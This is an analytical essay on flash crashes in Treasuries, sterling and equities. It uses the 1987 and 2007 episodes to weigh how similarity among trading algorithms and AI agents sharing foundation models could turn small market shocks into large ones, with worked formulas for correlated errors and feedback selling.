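Traders commonly explained the 2014 rally as a failure in the futures market that spread to the cash market. In February 2016 a team of JPMorgan analysts led by Joshua Younger argued the reverse, according to ThinkAdvisor's *JPMorgan has new theory about what really caused the flash rally* (2016). They found that trading in the ten-year note surged shortly before the steep fall in yields, whereas futures trading peaked only after the yield had reached its low. Younger said this meant futures were, to some extent, following the cash market. Futures were also cheaper to trade that day, and the distribution of their depth across the order book was more stable.

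The theory fits well with the official finding that bank dealers stopped offering to sell in the cash market. But the official staff also found that prices in the two markets stayed closely linked throughout, with automated trades in one often following trades in the other by about five milliseconds. When markets are that closely linked, the time when volume peaked is weak evidence of where the price first moved.

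JPMorgan also had an interest in the question. It is a large bond dealer, and its analysts partly blamed regulation that had made it more expensive for banks to hold bonds. US regulators later fined the bank more than $920 million for manipulative trading between 2009 and 2016, some of it in Treasuries. Barnes points out in *CFTC & SEC* that the 2014 rally fell within that period, but that does not show that manipulation caused the rally.

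If the analysts were right, the trouble began with a shortage of dealers willing to hold bonds, and similarity among futures-trading programs would explain less of it. *A Look Back at the October 15, 2014, Flash Rally* (2019), on the New York Fed's blog Liberty Street Economics, still described the episode as having no clear cause. The investigation led to better records. Since July 2017, FINRA has required its member brokers to report their Treasury trades.

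### Forty seconds in sterling

Shortly after midnight in London on 7 October 2016, the pound fell from $1.26 to about $1.15. The fall took around 40 seconds and most of it reversed within ten minutes, according to *The 2016 Sterling Flash Episode*, by Noss, Crowley-Reidy and Pedace (2018) of the Bank of England. Currencies have no central exchange. Banks and other dealers quote prices to clients and each other, partly on electronic platforms, so no single order book covers the whole market.

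The Markets Committee of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, conducted the official investigation. Its report, *The sterling 'flash event' of 7 October 2016* (BIS, 2017), attributes the fall to a "confluence of factors" and particularly emphasizes the time of day and trading that the falling price mechanically triggered.

The BIS report, quoted at length in Pound Sterling Live's *Flash crash of the Pound*, divides the episode into three stages. The pound first fell quickly but in an orderly way, from $1.26 to around $1.24. In eight seconds of this fall, traders exchanged about £252 million for dollars on the Reuters platform, mostly because sellers were accepting whatever buyers offered. The gap between buying and selling prices hardly changed. Several minutes of extreme dysfunction followed, in which the pound fell much further, rebounded and swung widely,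 while fewer firms traded, and in smaller amounts. Liquidity then returned over several hours.

The official low on Reuters was $1.1491, according to Finance Magnates' *Thomson Reuters Officially Confirms GBP/USD Lowest Spot Rate*. Measured to that low, about four-fifths of sterling's fall came after the orderly stage, when there was less trading.

Noss and colleagues estimated how far the recorded selling should have moved the price, using a model of price impact based on past trading in the pound. They applied it to a Reuters platform that handles 5% to 10% of immediate trading between the pound and the dollar. The model implied a fall of 1.03% to 2.87%. The pound fell 1.8% in the first 15 seconds, which is within that range, but the whole fall was several times larger.

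The gap suggests that disappearing liquidity caused most of the fall. This evidence is indirect, though, because the model reflects past conditions and the researchers could not see selling on other platforms. Their order-book data are more direct. In the minute before the fall, orders worth about £60 million stood at the ten best prices. By about 00:07:17 there were almost no buy orders.

### What kept people selling

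Sterling fell after New York had closed and before Tokyo had opened, when few people trade it. The staff on duty in Asia tended to have less experience with the currency and lower risk limits. The BIS thought some of them also knew less about which trading algorithms suited the conditions, and that this appeared to have amplified the fall.

Some firms had to sell more pounds because the price was falling. Suppose a bank has sold a customer the right to sell the bank £100 million at $1.20 a pound. At $1.26 the customer will probably never use that right, so the bank might protect itself by selling £20 million in advance. At $1.22 the customer is more likely to use it, so the bank might want to have sold £40 million, and must then sell another £20 million. (These amounts are invented.) Any bank that has sold such a contract and wants to stay protected will sell as the pound falls, whatever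 software it uses. The BIS's *Report on sterling "flash event" released by the Markets Committee* (2017) says there was significant demand to sell pounds for this kind of hedging.

Stop-loss orders added to the selling as the price fell past their trigger levels. Both kinds of selling respond to falling prices and push them lower, and both follow rules that many firms share. A similar process may have contributed to the 2014 Treasury rally. Some traders suspected that dealers had to buy Treasuries to hedge options as yields fell, but the official staff had only anecdotal evidence for this.

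IBTimes UK's *Pound hit by 'flash crash' in Asia before limping back up* reports that one analyst thought a news-reading program might have triggered the fall in sterling, while others pointed to a *Financial Times* story in which the French president called for tough Brexit negotiations. If many programs had misread the same headline, that would have been a clear example of a common shock. But the BIS found that the media report it examined came out shortly after the fall had begun and contained no new information, so that report could not have started the selling, though it could have added a little to it.

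Nobody has established where the initial selling came from. The BIS found no firm evidence of a typing error or deliberate manipulation but did not rule out either, and it did not discuss individual banks. The Irish Times' *What caused October's sterling flash crash?* cites a *Financial Times* report that regulators had looked at the activity of a Japan-based trader at Citi, and adds that Citi said its trading operations had functioned appropriately.

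### When a reference price disappeared

The clearest example of a shared input in either episode is the price of sterling futures. Some firms that trade pounds for immediate exchange are thought to use the futures price to guide their own prices. During the 2016 fall in sterling, an automatic safeguard paused futures trading. CME Group's *CME Globex Notices* (2015) describe one safeguard of this kind, Velocity Logic, which halts a market if the price moves more than a set number of points within one or two seconds.

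The pause removed that guide while the rest of the currency market stayed open. The main electronic platform for immediate trading was also running out of orders. A market maker that relied on either source could no longer judge what a pound was worth, so it made sense to stop quoting. The BIS concluded that the pause and the shortage of orders had encouraged firms that relied on data from these two venues to withdraw.

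In 2010 a five-second pause in futures trading came just before the recovery. In 2016 a similar safeguard may have deepened sterling's fall, because firms in another market depended on the price it interrupted. Noss and colleagues caution that it is difficult to know how much the 2016 pause contributed. Still, this mechanism differs from a shared model, because two firms with entirely different programs would both stop trading if their programs needed the same missing price.

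Sinclair (2019) adds in *Anatomy of flash events* that the fall began on several trading venues within microseconds. Programs that follow the same prices could produce that pattern, but so could a single seller using several venues at once.

### Which firms left

In a speech that the BIS published, Chris Salmon of the Bank of England said that both human and automated traders had pulled back when faced with unexpected volatility. He added that officials could describe how the crash unfolded, but that this did not mean they could explain why it happened that particular night.

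In June 2018 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial markets in the UK, published more detail in *Flash Crash in an OTC Market* (Schroeder, Allan and colleagues, 2018). The paper covers about 30,000 transactions in currency derivatives during the 21 minutes of the crash. Most were agreements to exchange pounds and dollars at a set price on a later date. Firms make these deals directly with one another and must report them to the regulator.

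Dealers, including investment banks, almost stopped trading. Their volume fell from about £32 million a second to £0.2 million, and the cost of buying and then selling through them rose to about 60 times its normal level. This comparison slightly overstates the fall in volume, because the £32 million in the FCA's *New data sheds light on sterling flash crash* (2018) is the normal level over a whole day, and trading would have been light at midnight anyway.

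Dealers also almost stopped trading with each other, which is more telling. A dealer that buys pounds from a client normally passes the risk on to another dealer. Trades between dealers usually made up 61% of this market, but during the crash they made up 2%, and dealers could hedge only 31% of their trades with clients. This is contagion rather than correlated failure, because each dealer that left made it harder for the others to sell unwanted pounds and so gave them a reason to leave too.

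Hedge funds, asset managers and high-frequency traders took over some of the trading. Financial firms other than dealers were involved in 98% of trading during the crash, compared with 35% normally. That share may have risen largely because others stopped trading, and the FCA noted that the amounts were too small to halt the fall. Still, the finding goes against the usual account, in which banks provide stability and high-frequency traders withdraw.

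Schroeder and colleagues also tested explanations that economists had developed for earlier crashes. They found no support for Easley and colleagues' "toxic" order flow account of the 2010 crash, in which dealers left because their clients knew more than they did. In the sterling data, the dealers were better informed than their clients, and the evidence fitted better with dealers being unwilling to hold pounds they could not pass on.

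The researchers also found a feedback loop between derivatives and the spot market, where currencies are exchanged immediately. Dealers in each market learn from prices in the other, so when trading dries up in one, dealers in the other become less certain and demand a larger reward for taking risks. The FCA estimated that this loop made illiquidity in the spot market 12% worse, which is a modest part of the total. The transaction data also come from derivatives, so they do not show who cancelled buy orders in the spot market during the first 40 seconds.

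Different firms have withdrawn in other episodes, so automation alone does not predict which firms will withdraw. *HFTs and dealer banks*, an FCA study of currency trading between 2012 and 2015, found that high-frequency traders withdrew almost completely in January 2015, when Switzerland stopped limiting the value of the franc against the euro, while dealer banks remained.

### Comparing 2010, 2014 and 2016

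| | 6 May 2010: US futures, shares and ETFs | 15 October 2014: US Treasuries | 7 October 2016: sterling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Large automated futures sale that ignored price | Unknown; weak retail data an hour earlier | Heavy selling of unknown origin |
| State of liquidity | Thinning beforehand; futures buy orders below 1% of that morning's depth near the bottom | About 20% of average depth | Thin midnight market; almost no buy orders at times |
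| Who withdrew | Many firms trading shares and ETFs | Bank dealers briefly stopped offering to sell; principal trading firms cut order sizes | Dealers, including investment banks; both people and programs |
| Shared rule or input | Firms' pause rules, which used different combinations of signals | None established; possibly the visible order book | Option hedging, stop-loss orders, and prices from the same trading venues |
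| Duration | 13 minutes down, 23 back | 6 minutes up in price, 5 back | About 40 seconds down, most of it back within 10 minutes |
| Lasting damage | Losses on trades that exchanges did not cancel | None established; worries about confidence | No material losses at systemically important institutions; losses for some traders and companies |

The financial system absorbed all three shocks, but individual firms and investors could still lose a lot of money. The retailer Sports Direct lost £15 million in the sterling crash, about 5% of its net profit, according to BSI Economics' *Analysis of the flash crash that hit the British pound*.

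Neither official investigation of the later episodes established that firms were using similar models. The staff report on the Treasury rally came closest, in two appendices. In one, the staff wrote that rapid trading across markets was consistent with programs responding to "common trading signals" or profiting from small price gaps. In the other, on the general risks of automated trading, they warned that liquidity can suffer more "if firms react to an event in a similar manner". That warning was about what could happen, and the staff's evidence from 15 October pointed to several strategies.

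In its abstract and press release on sterling, the BIS attributes the fall to the time of day, option hedging, stop-loss orders and limited staff expertise, and does not list similar models as a cause. The BIS did identify reliance on common prices, which is a form of similarity, but firms can share a price feed without sharing anything else.

These findings do not prove that the models were different, either. Trade records show when a firm bought, sold or cancelled an order, but not the code or training data behind the decision. Two firms running the same program could therefore leave much the same records as two firms that independently decided to protect themselves.

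## In which market episodes did similar strategies demonstrably fail together?

The events of October 1987 and August 2007 are better evidence about similarity than those of 2010, 2014 and 2016, because investigators know or can work out what the traders had in common. In October 1987 many investors followed the same kind of formula, and in August 2007 many funds probably held much the same shares. Neither event was strictly a flash crash, since both played out over days.

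### A formula that sold into a falling market

Portfolio insurance was a trading rule, despite its name. *A Brief History of the 1987 Stock Market Crash* (Carlson, 2007) explains that computer models calculated how much an investor should hold in shares and how much in cash at each level of the market. The rule was to hold fewer shares as prices fell and more as prices rose.

Suppose a pension fund has $100 million and wants never to drop below $80 million. A simple version of the rule puts three times the difference between those amounts, or $60 million, into shares and keeps the rest in cash. If share prices fall 10%, the shares are worth $54 million and the fund has $94 million. It is now only $14 million above its minimum, so the rule allows $42 million of shares and the fund has to sell $12 million. The numbers are invented, and the commercial versions used more elaborate mathematics.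 The fund's managers don't need an opinion about the economy to make this sale, and every other fund with the same rule has to sell in response to the same fall in prices.

A firm known as LOR devised portfolio insurance, and others copied it. In stories.finance's *Investigating the 1987 Stock Market Crash*, a member of the presidential task force that investigated the crash recalls that portfolio insurance covered $60 billion to $90 billion of shares by October 1987. A week before the crash, the *Wall Street Journal* reported critics' fears that the strategy could turn a decline into a rout.

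The decline began on 14 October with news of a larger-than-expected US trade deficit and reports of a bill in Congress to end tax benefits for financing takeovers. The S&P 500 lost more than 9% that week. By Friday evening the insurers had not made all the sales their models required. Other institutions could guess that these sales were coming and sold first, so the formula also influenced investors who did not use it.

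On Monday 19 October 1987, when the Dow fell 22.6%, three portfolio insurers sold just under $2 billion of shares and the equivalent of another $2.8 billion in futures, according to the Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988). Market makers were far too small to absorb these sales. The New York Stock Exchange's specialists, who were supposed to keep trading orderly, bought just under $486 million of shares, and the traders who played a similar role in the futures market bought a net $221 million. The task force blamed an "illusion of liquidity". Each investor had counted on being able to sell quickly, which was realistic only as long as the others were not selling, but "everyone showed up on the same side of the market at once".

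No one seriously disputes that the insurers sold together. How much of the crash they caused is another matter. Under what *Stock Market Crashes* (1993), published by the Boston Fed, calls the "Cascade Theory", their selling pushed futures below the price of the underlying shares, arbitrageurs then sold shares, and the lower share prices triggered more insurance sales. Carlson reports that regulators disagreed about this. Portfolio insurers made roughly 40% of the futures sales that did not come from market makers, which leaves 60% for everyone else. A committee of the Chicago Mercantile Exchange concluded that the strategy could not by itself explain the size of the crash, and the acting chairman of the CFTC said that the trading his agency had examined did not fit the cascade theory at all. (Both the exchange and the CFTC had some interest in defending futures.)

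Prices also stayed down, with the Dow settling between 1,900 and 2,000 in late 1987, compared with about 2,500 before the fall. The formula better explains how sharply prices fell that Monday than why they stayed lower.

Even so, the 1987 crash resembles the feared failure of AI agents more closely than any of the flash crashes do, because a few suppliers ran one kind of formula for many clients. *Stock Index Futures and Stock Market Activity in October 1987* traces almost all of the customers' portfolio hedging and index arbitrage in the futures market to 16 firms, four of them portfolio insurers. Much of the selling by clients who may have looked independent came from a few computer models.

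### Funds that did not know how alike they were

The quantitative hedge funds that lost money in August 2007 had, as far as anyone knows, built their models separately. They bought shares their models rated highly and sold short an equal value of shares their models rated poorly. (To sell short is to borrow a share and sell it, hoping to buy it back more cheaply.) If the whole market fell, gains on the shares they had sold short were supposed to offset losses on the shares they had bought.

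In the week of 6 August, some of the most successful of these funds suffered record losses. One Goldman Sachs fund reportedly lost more than 30% of its value, although there were no unusual moves in the main stock, bond and currency markets on the 7th and 8th.

Hedge funds keep their holdings secret, so Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, simulated a much simpler strategy and looked for signs of distress in its returns. Each day the strategy buys the shares that did worse than average the day before and sells short those that did better. With *N* shares in the market, the position in each one is:

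−(its return yesterday − the average return yesterday) / *N*

The strategy therefore shorts a share that beat the average by two percentage points twice as heavily as one that beat it by one. It makes money when yesterday's moves reverse, as small moves often do, and loses money when they continue, as happens when someone liquidates a large portfolio over several days.

| Date in August 2007 | Simulated return, without extra borrowing |
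|---|---|
| Tuesday 7 | −1.16% |
| Wednesday 8 | −2.83% |
| Thursday 9 | −2.86% |
| Friday 10 | +5.92% |

These were enormous moves for a strategy whose daily returns had a standard deviation of about half a percentage point in 2006. The strategy lost only 0.43% over the whole week, but funds that traded with borrowed money had their losses multiplied, and many cut their positions before Friday and missed part of the rebound. With borrowing that multiplied returns by four, the strategy would have lost over 11% on Thursday and gained almost 24% on Friday.

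Khandani and Lo infer that at least one large fund had to sell in a hurry, possibly to raise cash after losses on mortgage-related investments. As it sold the shares it owned and bought back those it had sold short, it moved prices against every fund with similar positions. Those funds then reduced their own positions, by choice or because they had reached their lenders' limits, which moved prices further. The rebound supports this account, because price moves caused by bad news about the companies would not have reversed by Friday.

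Losses were also among the worst in some groups of mid-sized companies, where Khandani and Lo would expect such funds to be most active because the smallest companies' shares are too hard to trade in bulk and the largest companies' shares offer this kind of strategy too little profit.

Khandani and Lo give two reasons why separate firms would end up with the same positions. The firms searched the same historical data and found the same profitable patterns, and many used the same few commercial risk models. Daníelsson and colleagues later feared that AI would have a similar effect, making firms more alike as each gets better at the same task. Khandani and Lo's explanation also counts somewhat against Cowen's hope that the search for profit will keep strategies diverse. As competition grew, the average daily return of their simulated strategy, before trading costs, fell from 1.38% in 1995 to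 0.13% in 2007. Khandani and Lo think funds responded by borrowing more, which made the eventual losses worse.

A follow-up with the same title, *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2008), uses records of individual trades. Its simulations suggest that the selling began in July, with a 45-minute burst on 1 August and a longer one on the morning of 6 August. From 8 August, firms that normally acted as market makers seem to have pulled back. Khandani and Lo call these conclusions speculative and tentative, and no fund has released the records that could settle them.

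I would call this contagion rather than correlated error, because the losses spread from fund to fund through prices. The funds' models had not obviously misjudged the companies, and Khandani and Lo see no breakdown in any particular algorithm. But the funds whose portfolios overlapped most with the first seller's lost the most. Nothing in the records of 2010, 2014 or 2016 ties the damage to similarity so directly.

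### Shared news, shared rules and a fault in one firm

On 23 April 2013 hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to announce that two explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. The S&P 500 fell by about 1% within minutes, a paper loss of well over $100 billion, and recovered almost as quickly once the agency and the White House denied the story. The tweet was a clear example of a common shock, and researchers have since replayed the episode with language models. Commentators blamed programs that trade on headlines, but people read the tweet too, and other programs may have sold only because prices were falling. The episode is good evidence that one false input can move a whole market. It is weak evidence that the programs reading the tweet had similar designs, because selling would have been the right response to a true report, and quite different programs could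 all have sold for that reason.

In the cryptocurrency crash of 10 October 2025, the shared rule came from the exchanges. Cryptocurrency traders often bet with borrowed money, and exchanges automatically close a trader's position when the collateral falls below a set level. After President Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff on Chinese goods, exchanges closed about $19 billion of such positions within roughly a day, by the most widely quoted count. The traders may have had nothing in common beyond having bet on rising prices, but the exchanges' rules forced many of them to sell at once. The total does not establish how far prices would have fallen without the forced sales. The 1987 crash had a similar mechanism and left the same question open.

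The loss at Knight Capital, a US trading firm, did not depend on similarity between strategies, though it often appears on the same lists. On 1 August 2012 Knight was running new software on seven of its eight order-routing servers. Technicians had missed the eighth, where an instruction meant for the new code activated an old, disused function that kept sending orders without registering that they had already been filled. The other seven servers worked properly. According to the SEC's order against the firm, 212 customer orders led to more than four million trades in 45 minutes, and Knight lost over $460 million. A firm in that position needs careful installation and a quick way to stop its own orders. A greater variety of programs elsewhere in the market would not have helped Knight.

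### Are algorithms' trades more alike than people's?

*Rise of the Machines*, a Federal Reserve working paper by Chaboud, Chiquoine and colleagues, is the most useful study of how algorithms behave on ordinary days, which famous cases can't show. It uses minute-by-minute records for 2006 and 2007 from EBS, a platform on which banks and some hedge funds trade currencies. The platform recorded whether a person or a computer had placed each order.

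Their test of similarity rests on a simple idea, that two programs which both want to buy can't trade with each other. If computers act alike, they should trade with one another less often than chance would suggest. Suppose computers place 40% of the waiting orders and also make 40% of the decisions to accept one. Out of 100 trades, one might see (with invented numbers):

| Who placed the waiting order | Who accepted it | Random matching | Computers acting alike |
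|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 36 | 30 |
| Computer | Person | 24 | 30 |
| Person | Computer | 24 | 30 |
| Computer | Computer | 16 | 10 |

For computers and people separately, the researchers divide the number of times the group accepts people's orders by the number of times it accepts computers' orders. They then divide the computers' ratio by the people's ratio. Random matching gives (24 ÷ 16) ÷ (36 ÷ 24) = 1. The last column gives (30 ÷ 10) ÷ (30 ÷ 30) = 3.

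In the real data the average was above 1 for all three currency pairs, and for the euro against the dollar it was above 1 every day. A revised version, *Rise of the Machines* (Chaboud, Chiquoine and colleagues, 2013), goes back to 2003 and finds values above 1 on more than 95% of days. The authors acknowledge that this does not quite prove that the programs acted alike. Whenever computers trade less with each other than chance predicts, people must also trade less with each other, so the same numbers could come from people acting alike. The authors favor the explanation that the programs acted alike, partly because the measure was highest for the euro against the yen, where many early programs were known to chase the same opportunities.

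Chaboud and colleagues found no clear evidence that this similarity made prices more volatile. A plain comparison suggests that computers traded more on volatile days, but the volatility may have attracted the computer trading. They therefore used the share of trading floors equipped for computer trading, which takes months to change and so can't respond to one day's volatility. With that correction, more computer trading was associated with slightly lower volatility, if it had any effect. By their rough calculation, a typical monthly increase in computer trading would have reduced annual volatility in the euro-dollar rate from 6.82% to 6.72%. Most of the estimates were statistically indistinguishable from zero.

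Similarity among the algorithms even helped remove one kind of pricing error. Sometimes a trader could change dollars into euros, euros into yen and yen back into dollars, and end up with more dollars. Opportunities of this kind worth at least one basis point existed about 0.5% of the time in 2003 and 2004 but only 0.03% in 2007. The 2013 version finds fewer of them when the algorithms' strategies were more alike. When many programs trade against the same pricing error, they remove it faster.

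The same programs can do harm when they trade in the direction prices are already moving. On 16 August 2007, a week after the hedge funds' losses, the yen rose sharply against the dollar in two bursts. Both times, computers as a group sold dollars heavily, while the people who initiated trades bought and sold in almost equal amounts. Many investors had borrowed yen cheaply to invest elsewhere and were rushing to repay, and Chaboud and colleagues suspect that a number of algorithms were following this strategy. But they point out that the yen rose by about 7% in one day in October 1998, before the platform admitted algorithms, so people can evidently crowd into and out of a trade without them.

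This evidence is old, and the programs in it were much simpler than today's AI agents. Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, simulates a market in which AI agents manage money for many clients. The simulation separates the agents' opinions, which partly depend on their foundation model, from automatic rules that cut a client's holdings when volatility or losses rise. The automatic rules drove market-wide selling, which did not increase when more agents shared a model. Shared opinions mostly moved money from one stock to another, whereas the rules reduced holdings of all stocks at once. This result depends on the simulation's assumptions, and would be different if a model made its agents pessimistic about every stock. In a similar test, Kohli fed bad information to a single model provider, and the damage grew with the proportion of agents using that provider. Still, the main result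 fits the 1987 crash, when the trouble came from a shared instruction to sell rather than a shared forecast.

### The days nobody remembers

Many traders use similar strategies most of the time, so anyone who collects crashes and looks for similar strategies in them will probably find some. The important question is how often similarity leads to a crash, and answering it requires counting the days when similar programs traded without one. The disappearance of those small currency gaps involved far more trading days than all the famous episodes together.

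Share prices fell sharply on 11 and 12 September 1986, when investors were already using strategies based on stock index futures. SEC staff concluded that those strategies had added little to the size of the fall, though they may have made it happen faster. Khandani and Lo also simulated their strategy in August 1998, when Russia's default led to huge losses at hedge funds that traded bonds, and found no sign of stress in it. They suggest that by 2007 far more money was invested in such strategies and the funds involved had closer links to other markets. If so, a shared strategy can be harmless for years and become dangerous as more people adopt it.

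Averages can hide rare failures. In the published version of their study, Chaboud and colleagues (2014) conclude that the algorithms' similarity did not appear to harm the market, "at least not on average". Their original test of volatility covered 498 trading days. If similar programs had made the market slightly calmer on 497 of those days and much more volatile on one, the average could still have shown a calming effect.

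## How does similarity among agents turn a small shock into a large one?

Similar programs can trade for years without much harm, as currency algorithms did, but they can also take part in a crash. Two mechanisms explain much of the difference. When agents share an error, it doesn't average out across their decisions, so the initial price move is larger. Feedback selling, in which falling prices trigger more sales, then extends that move.

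### Errors that do not average out

Suppose *N* agents each estimate what a share is worth. Their errors average zero over time and all have the same standard deviation, *s*, which measures the typical size of an error. The errors of any two agents have a correlation of *r*, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always match. The variance of the average error (its standard deviation squared) comes from adding up *N* variances of *s*² and *N*(*N* − 1) covariances of *r* × *s*², then dividing by *N*²:

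variance of the average error = *s*² × [(1 − *r*)/*N* + *r*]

As *N* grows, (1 − *r*)/*N* shrinks towards zero but *r* doesn't change, so the variance never falls below *r* × *s*². Each agent's error can be treated as the sum of a part that all the agents share and a part of its own. Averaging over many agents cancels out the individual parts, but the shared part remains in full because it is the same for every agent.

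The effective number of independent agents is the number of fully independent agents whose average would vary as much as this one. The average of *n* independent errors has a variance of *s*²/*n*, so the effective number is:

*N* / [1 + (*N* − 1) × *r*]

For 1,000 agents this gives:

| Correlation *r* | Standard deviation of the average error | Effective number of agents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03*s* | 1,000 |
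| 0.01 | 0.10*s* | 91 |
| 0.1 | 0.32*s* | 9.9 |
| 0.48 | 0.69*s* | 2.1 |
| 1 | *s* | 1 |

Ross, So and colleagues (2026) estimated a correlation of about 0.48 for a group of language models in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*. At that correlation, a thousand agents count as roughly two independent ones, and adding a million more would make almost no difference. The calculation assumes that all the errors are equally large. If some pairs of agents are more alike than others, *r* is the average correlation over all pairs.

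The effective number measures how much averaging helps, not how much harm the agents do. Suppose a new generation of models cuts the typical error from $10 to $6 while the correlation rises from 0.3 to 0.6. In a large population, the effective number drops from 3.3 to 1.7, but the standard deviation of the average error also drops, from about $5.50 to $4.60. The title of the paper by Ross and colleagues suggests that better models can create a riskier system. For that to happen, the correlation has to rise by a larger factor than the variance of the individual errors falls.

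### Adding more model providers

Kohli extends the calculation to investment agents that run on models from several providers. Part of each agent's view, a share *h* of its variance, comes from the client's own circumstances. Two agents on the same provider's model therefore have a correlation of 1 − *h*. For two agents on different providers' models it is (1 − *h*) × *c*, where *c* is the correlation between the models themselves. The chance that two randomly chosen agents share a provider is *H*, the sum of the squared market shares. In a large population the effective number is then:

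1 / {(1 − *h*) × [*H* + (1 − *H*) × *c*]}

Kohli sets *h* at 0.4 and *c* at 0.48, the latter based on the estimate by Ross and colleagues.

| Market | *H* | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| One provider | 1 | 1.7 |
| Consumer chatbots, September 2026 | 0.66 | 2.0 |
| Business spending on model access, December 2025 | 0.28 | 2.7 |
| Countless small providers | 0 | 3.5 |

Splitting a monopoly into countless providers would only double the effective number, because models from different providers already agree so much. If *c* were 0.1, the same change would raise it tenfold, from 1.7 to 16.7. The benefit of more providers therefore depends heavily on how similar their models are.

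The weakest input is *h*, which Kohli chose rather than measured. If 80% of the variation in agents' views came from their clients' circumstances, the figure for the consumer market would be about 6 instead of 2. The market shares are also for general chatbot use, and the market for agents that people trust with their savings may be more or less concentrated.

### Agents can agree and be right

Agreement does no harm if the agents agree on the right price. Ross and colleagues separate harmless from harmful agreement by splitting each agent's action into a corrective part, which pushes the price towards the true value, and a residual, which is everything else. The corrective part is *k* times the gap between the true value and the price, where *k* measures how strongly the agent usually responds to gaps. If a share trades at $100 and is worth $120, the gap is $20. The residual might come from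 a recent price trend, a shortage of cash or a story in the news.

In their basic model, the price moves each round by the average of the agents' actions. As long as the true value stays put, this means:

new gap = (1 − *k*) × old gap − average residual

If every agent has a *k* of 0.5 and no residual, the gap halves each round, from $20 to $10, $5 and $2.50. If half of the agents trade at random instead, and their trades cancel out, the gap shrinks by only a quarter each round and is still about $8.40 after three rounds. The price approaches its true value faster in the first market because the agents there are identical.

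Correlation is harmful when it is between the agents' residuals. Unrelated residuals cancel, but if all the agents dislike the share for the same mistaken reason, the average residual keeps reopening the gap. The floor of *r* × *s*² applies to these residuals.

Even agents that agree on the right value can push the price further from it if they respond too strongly. With a *k* of 2.5, a gap of $20 becomes an overshoot of $30, then a gap of $45, and the error keeps growing. This might happen if each agent trades as though nobody else had noticed the opportunity. A thin market has the same effect, because each order moves the price further.

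The model's key assumption is that a true value exists independently of the trading. Researchers can set this value in a simulation, but nobody can observe it in a real market. A residual is whatever remains after a statistical fit to the gap, so it need not be a mistake. If all the agents noticed something else and reacted to it sensibly, that would also count as correlated residual behaviour.

Ross and colleagues divide the residual further, into a part common to one family of models, a part common to all agents because of their circumstances, and a part specific to each agent. Using several families reduces only the first part. For example, agents that start with identical amounts of cash will tend to run out at about the same time whichever model they use, and a false report that they all read can mislead them all. Ross and colleagues also assume that the quirks of different families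 are unrelated, which may be too optimistic if the developers trained their models on much the same data.

### A rare shock to a whole fleet

The average correlation between agents' failures can look harmless even if, on rare occasions, they all fail together. Suppose each of 1,000 agents fails on 5% of days, independently of the others, but on one day in a thousand a faulty update makes all of them fail. The correlation between two agents' failures is only about 0.02, and the effective number of independent agents is about 50, which looks fairly diverse. Yet the faulty update makes all 1,000 agents fail at once, compared with around 50 on an ordinary day.

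In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Federal Reserve System economists Nagaraj and Lee (2026) look at the average harm in the worst cases instead of the variance. In their model, the harm each agent does is the sum of a common shock, which hits all agents that share a foundation model, and a part specific to that agent.

In their numerical example, the common shock happens 3% of the time and adds 1 unit of harm per agent, while the agents' own harm averages 0.15, so expected harm is 0.18 per agent. In a very large fleet, the agents' own harm averages out to 0.15 even in the worst 5% of cases. The common shock is present in three-fifths of those cases, so their average harm is 0.15 + 3/5, or 0.75 per agent. Adding agents does not lower this average. Without the common shock, the average in the worst 5% of cases would approach 0.15 as the fleet grew, the same as in any other case.

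The result depends on the assumption that one event hits the whole fleet at once. Nagaraj and Lee chose the 3% figure as an illustration, and they call estimating such numbers from real deployments the central open problem. Their theorem shows that a larger fleet does not dilute a common shock, but it does not give the probability of such a shock.

### Selling that causes more selling

Up to this point, no agent has had to react to a falling price. Feedback selling begins when one does. Suppose each 1% fall triggers sales that push the price down by a further *b*%. Those sales trigger more, which lower the price by another *b*²%, and so on. As long as *b* is below 1, the total fall is:

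1 + *b* + *b*² + *b*³ + … = 1/(1 − *b*) times the first shock

If *b* is 0.6, a 1% shock becomes a 2.5% fall, and if *b* is 0.9, it becomes a 10% fall. If *b* is 1 or more, the sum has no limit, and the price keeps falling until something stops it, such as new buyers, a trading halt or sellers running out of assets to sell.

Kohli derives *b* from how much people sell after a given fall and how far those sales move the price. For example, under the simple version of the portfolio insurance rule used in 1987, a pension fund with $100 million sold $12 million of shares after a 10% fall, or about $1.2 million for each 1%. If funds worth $50 billion follow the rule, a 1% fall triggers $600 million of sales. If $1 billion of sales lowers the market by 1%, *b* is 0.6.

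Now suppose the same funds follow the same rule, but buyers grow cautious and market depth shrinks by a third, so that $667 million of sales lowers the market by 1%. Then *b* rises to 0.9, and the same 1% shock ends in a 10% fall instead of 2.5%. If depth shrinks by 40%, *b* reaches 1.

A selling rule can therefore look safe for years and become dangerous within minutes. During the Treasury rally of 2014, depth fell to about a fifth of its average. If price impact rises fivefold as a result, *b* goes from 0.15, which barely amplifies a shock, to 0.75, which multiplies it by four.

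This calculation assumes that price impact is proportional to the amount sold, and that each round of selling comes before new buyers arrive. Kohli's main simulations instead use a "square-root" rule, under which selling four times as much moves the price only twice as far. Researchers have found that this rule describes large orders well. Under it, *b* shrinks as selling grows, so cascades tend to limit themselves, and Kohli found no tipping point in the main simulations. But the rule suits a market in which buyers keep arriving. When market makers have abandoned an order book, the last thousand shares move the price much further than the first thousand, so *b* would rise as selling continued. In one robustness test, Kohli made liquidity shrink more sharply under stress, and one of the three simulated markets collapsed.

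Physicists and economists have tried to measure something like *b* in real markets. Filimonov and Sornette (2012), in *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets*, modeled price changes in E-Mini futures as a Hawkes process, in which each event makes further events more likely for a while. The model's branching ratio is the average number of further changes that each change directly triggers. At a ratio of 0.8, one change from outside leads to five changes in all, by the same formula as before.

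Filimonov and Sornette found that the branching ratio rose between 1998 and 2010, and that growth in trading did not explain the rise. The review *Hawkes processes in finance* (2015) reports that other researchers found it had stayed constant and very close to 1. We can't get *b* from either finding, because the branching ratio counts upward and downward changes alike and ignores their size. If *b* had been close to 1 for a decade, small falls would often have turned into crashes.

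### The same orders at different times

Agents can make the same decision without acting on it at the same moment. Kohli considers a market in which buyers absorb a fraction *a* of the outstanding sales in each period. If a seller spreads an order evenly over *T* periods instead of selling everything at once, the largest price fall shrinks to this fraction of what it would have been:

[1 − (1 − *a*)^*T*] / (*a* × *T*)

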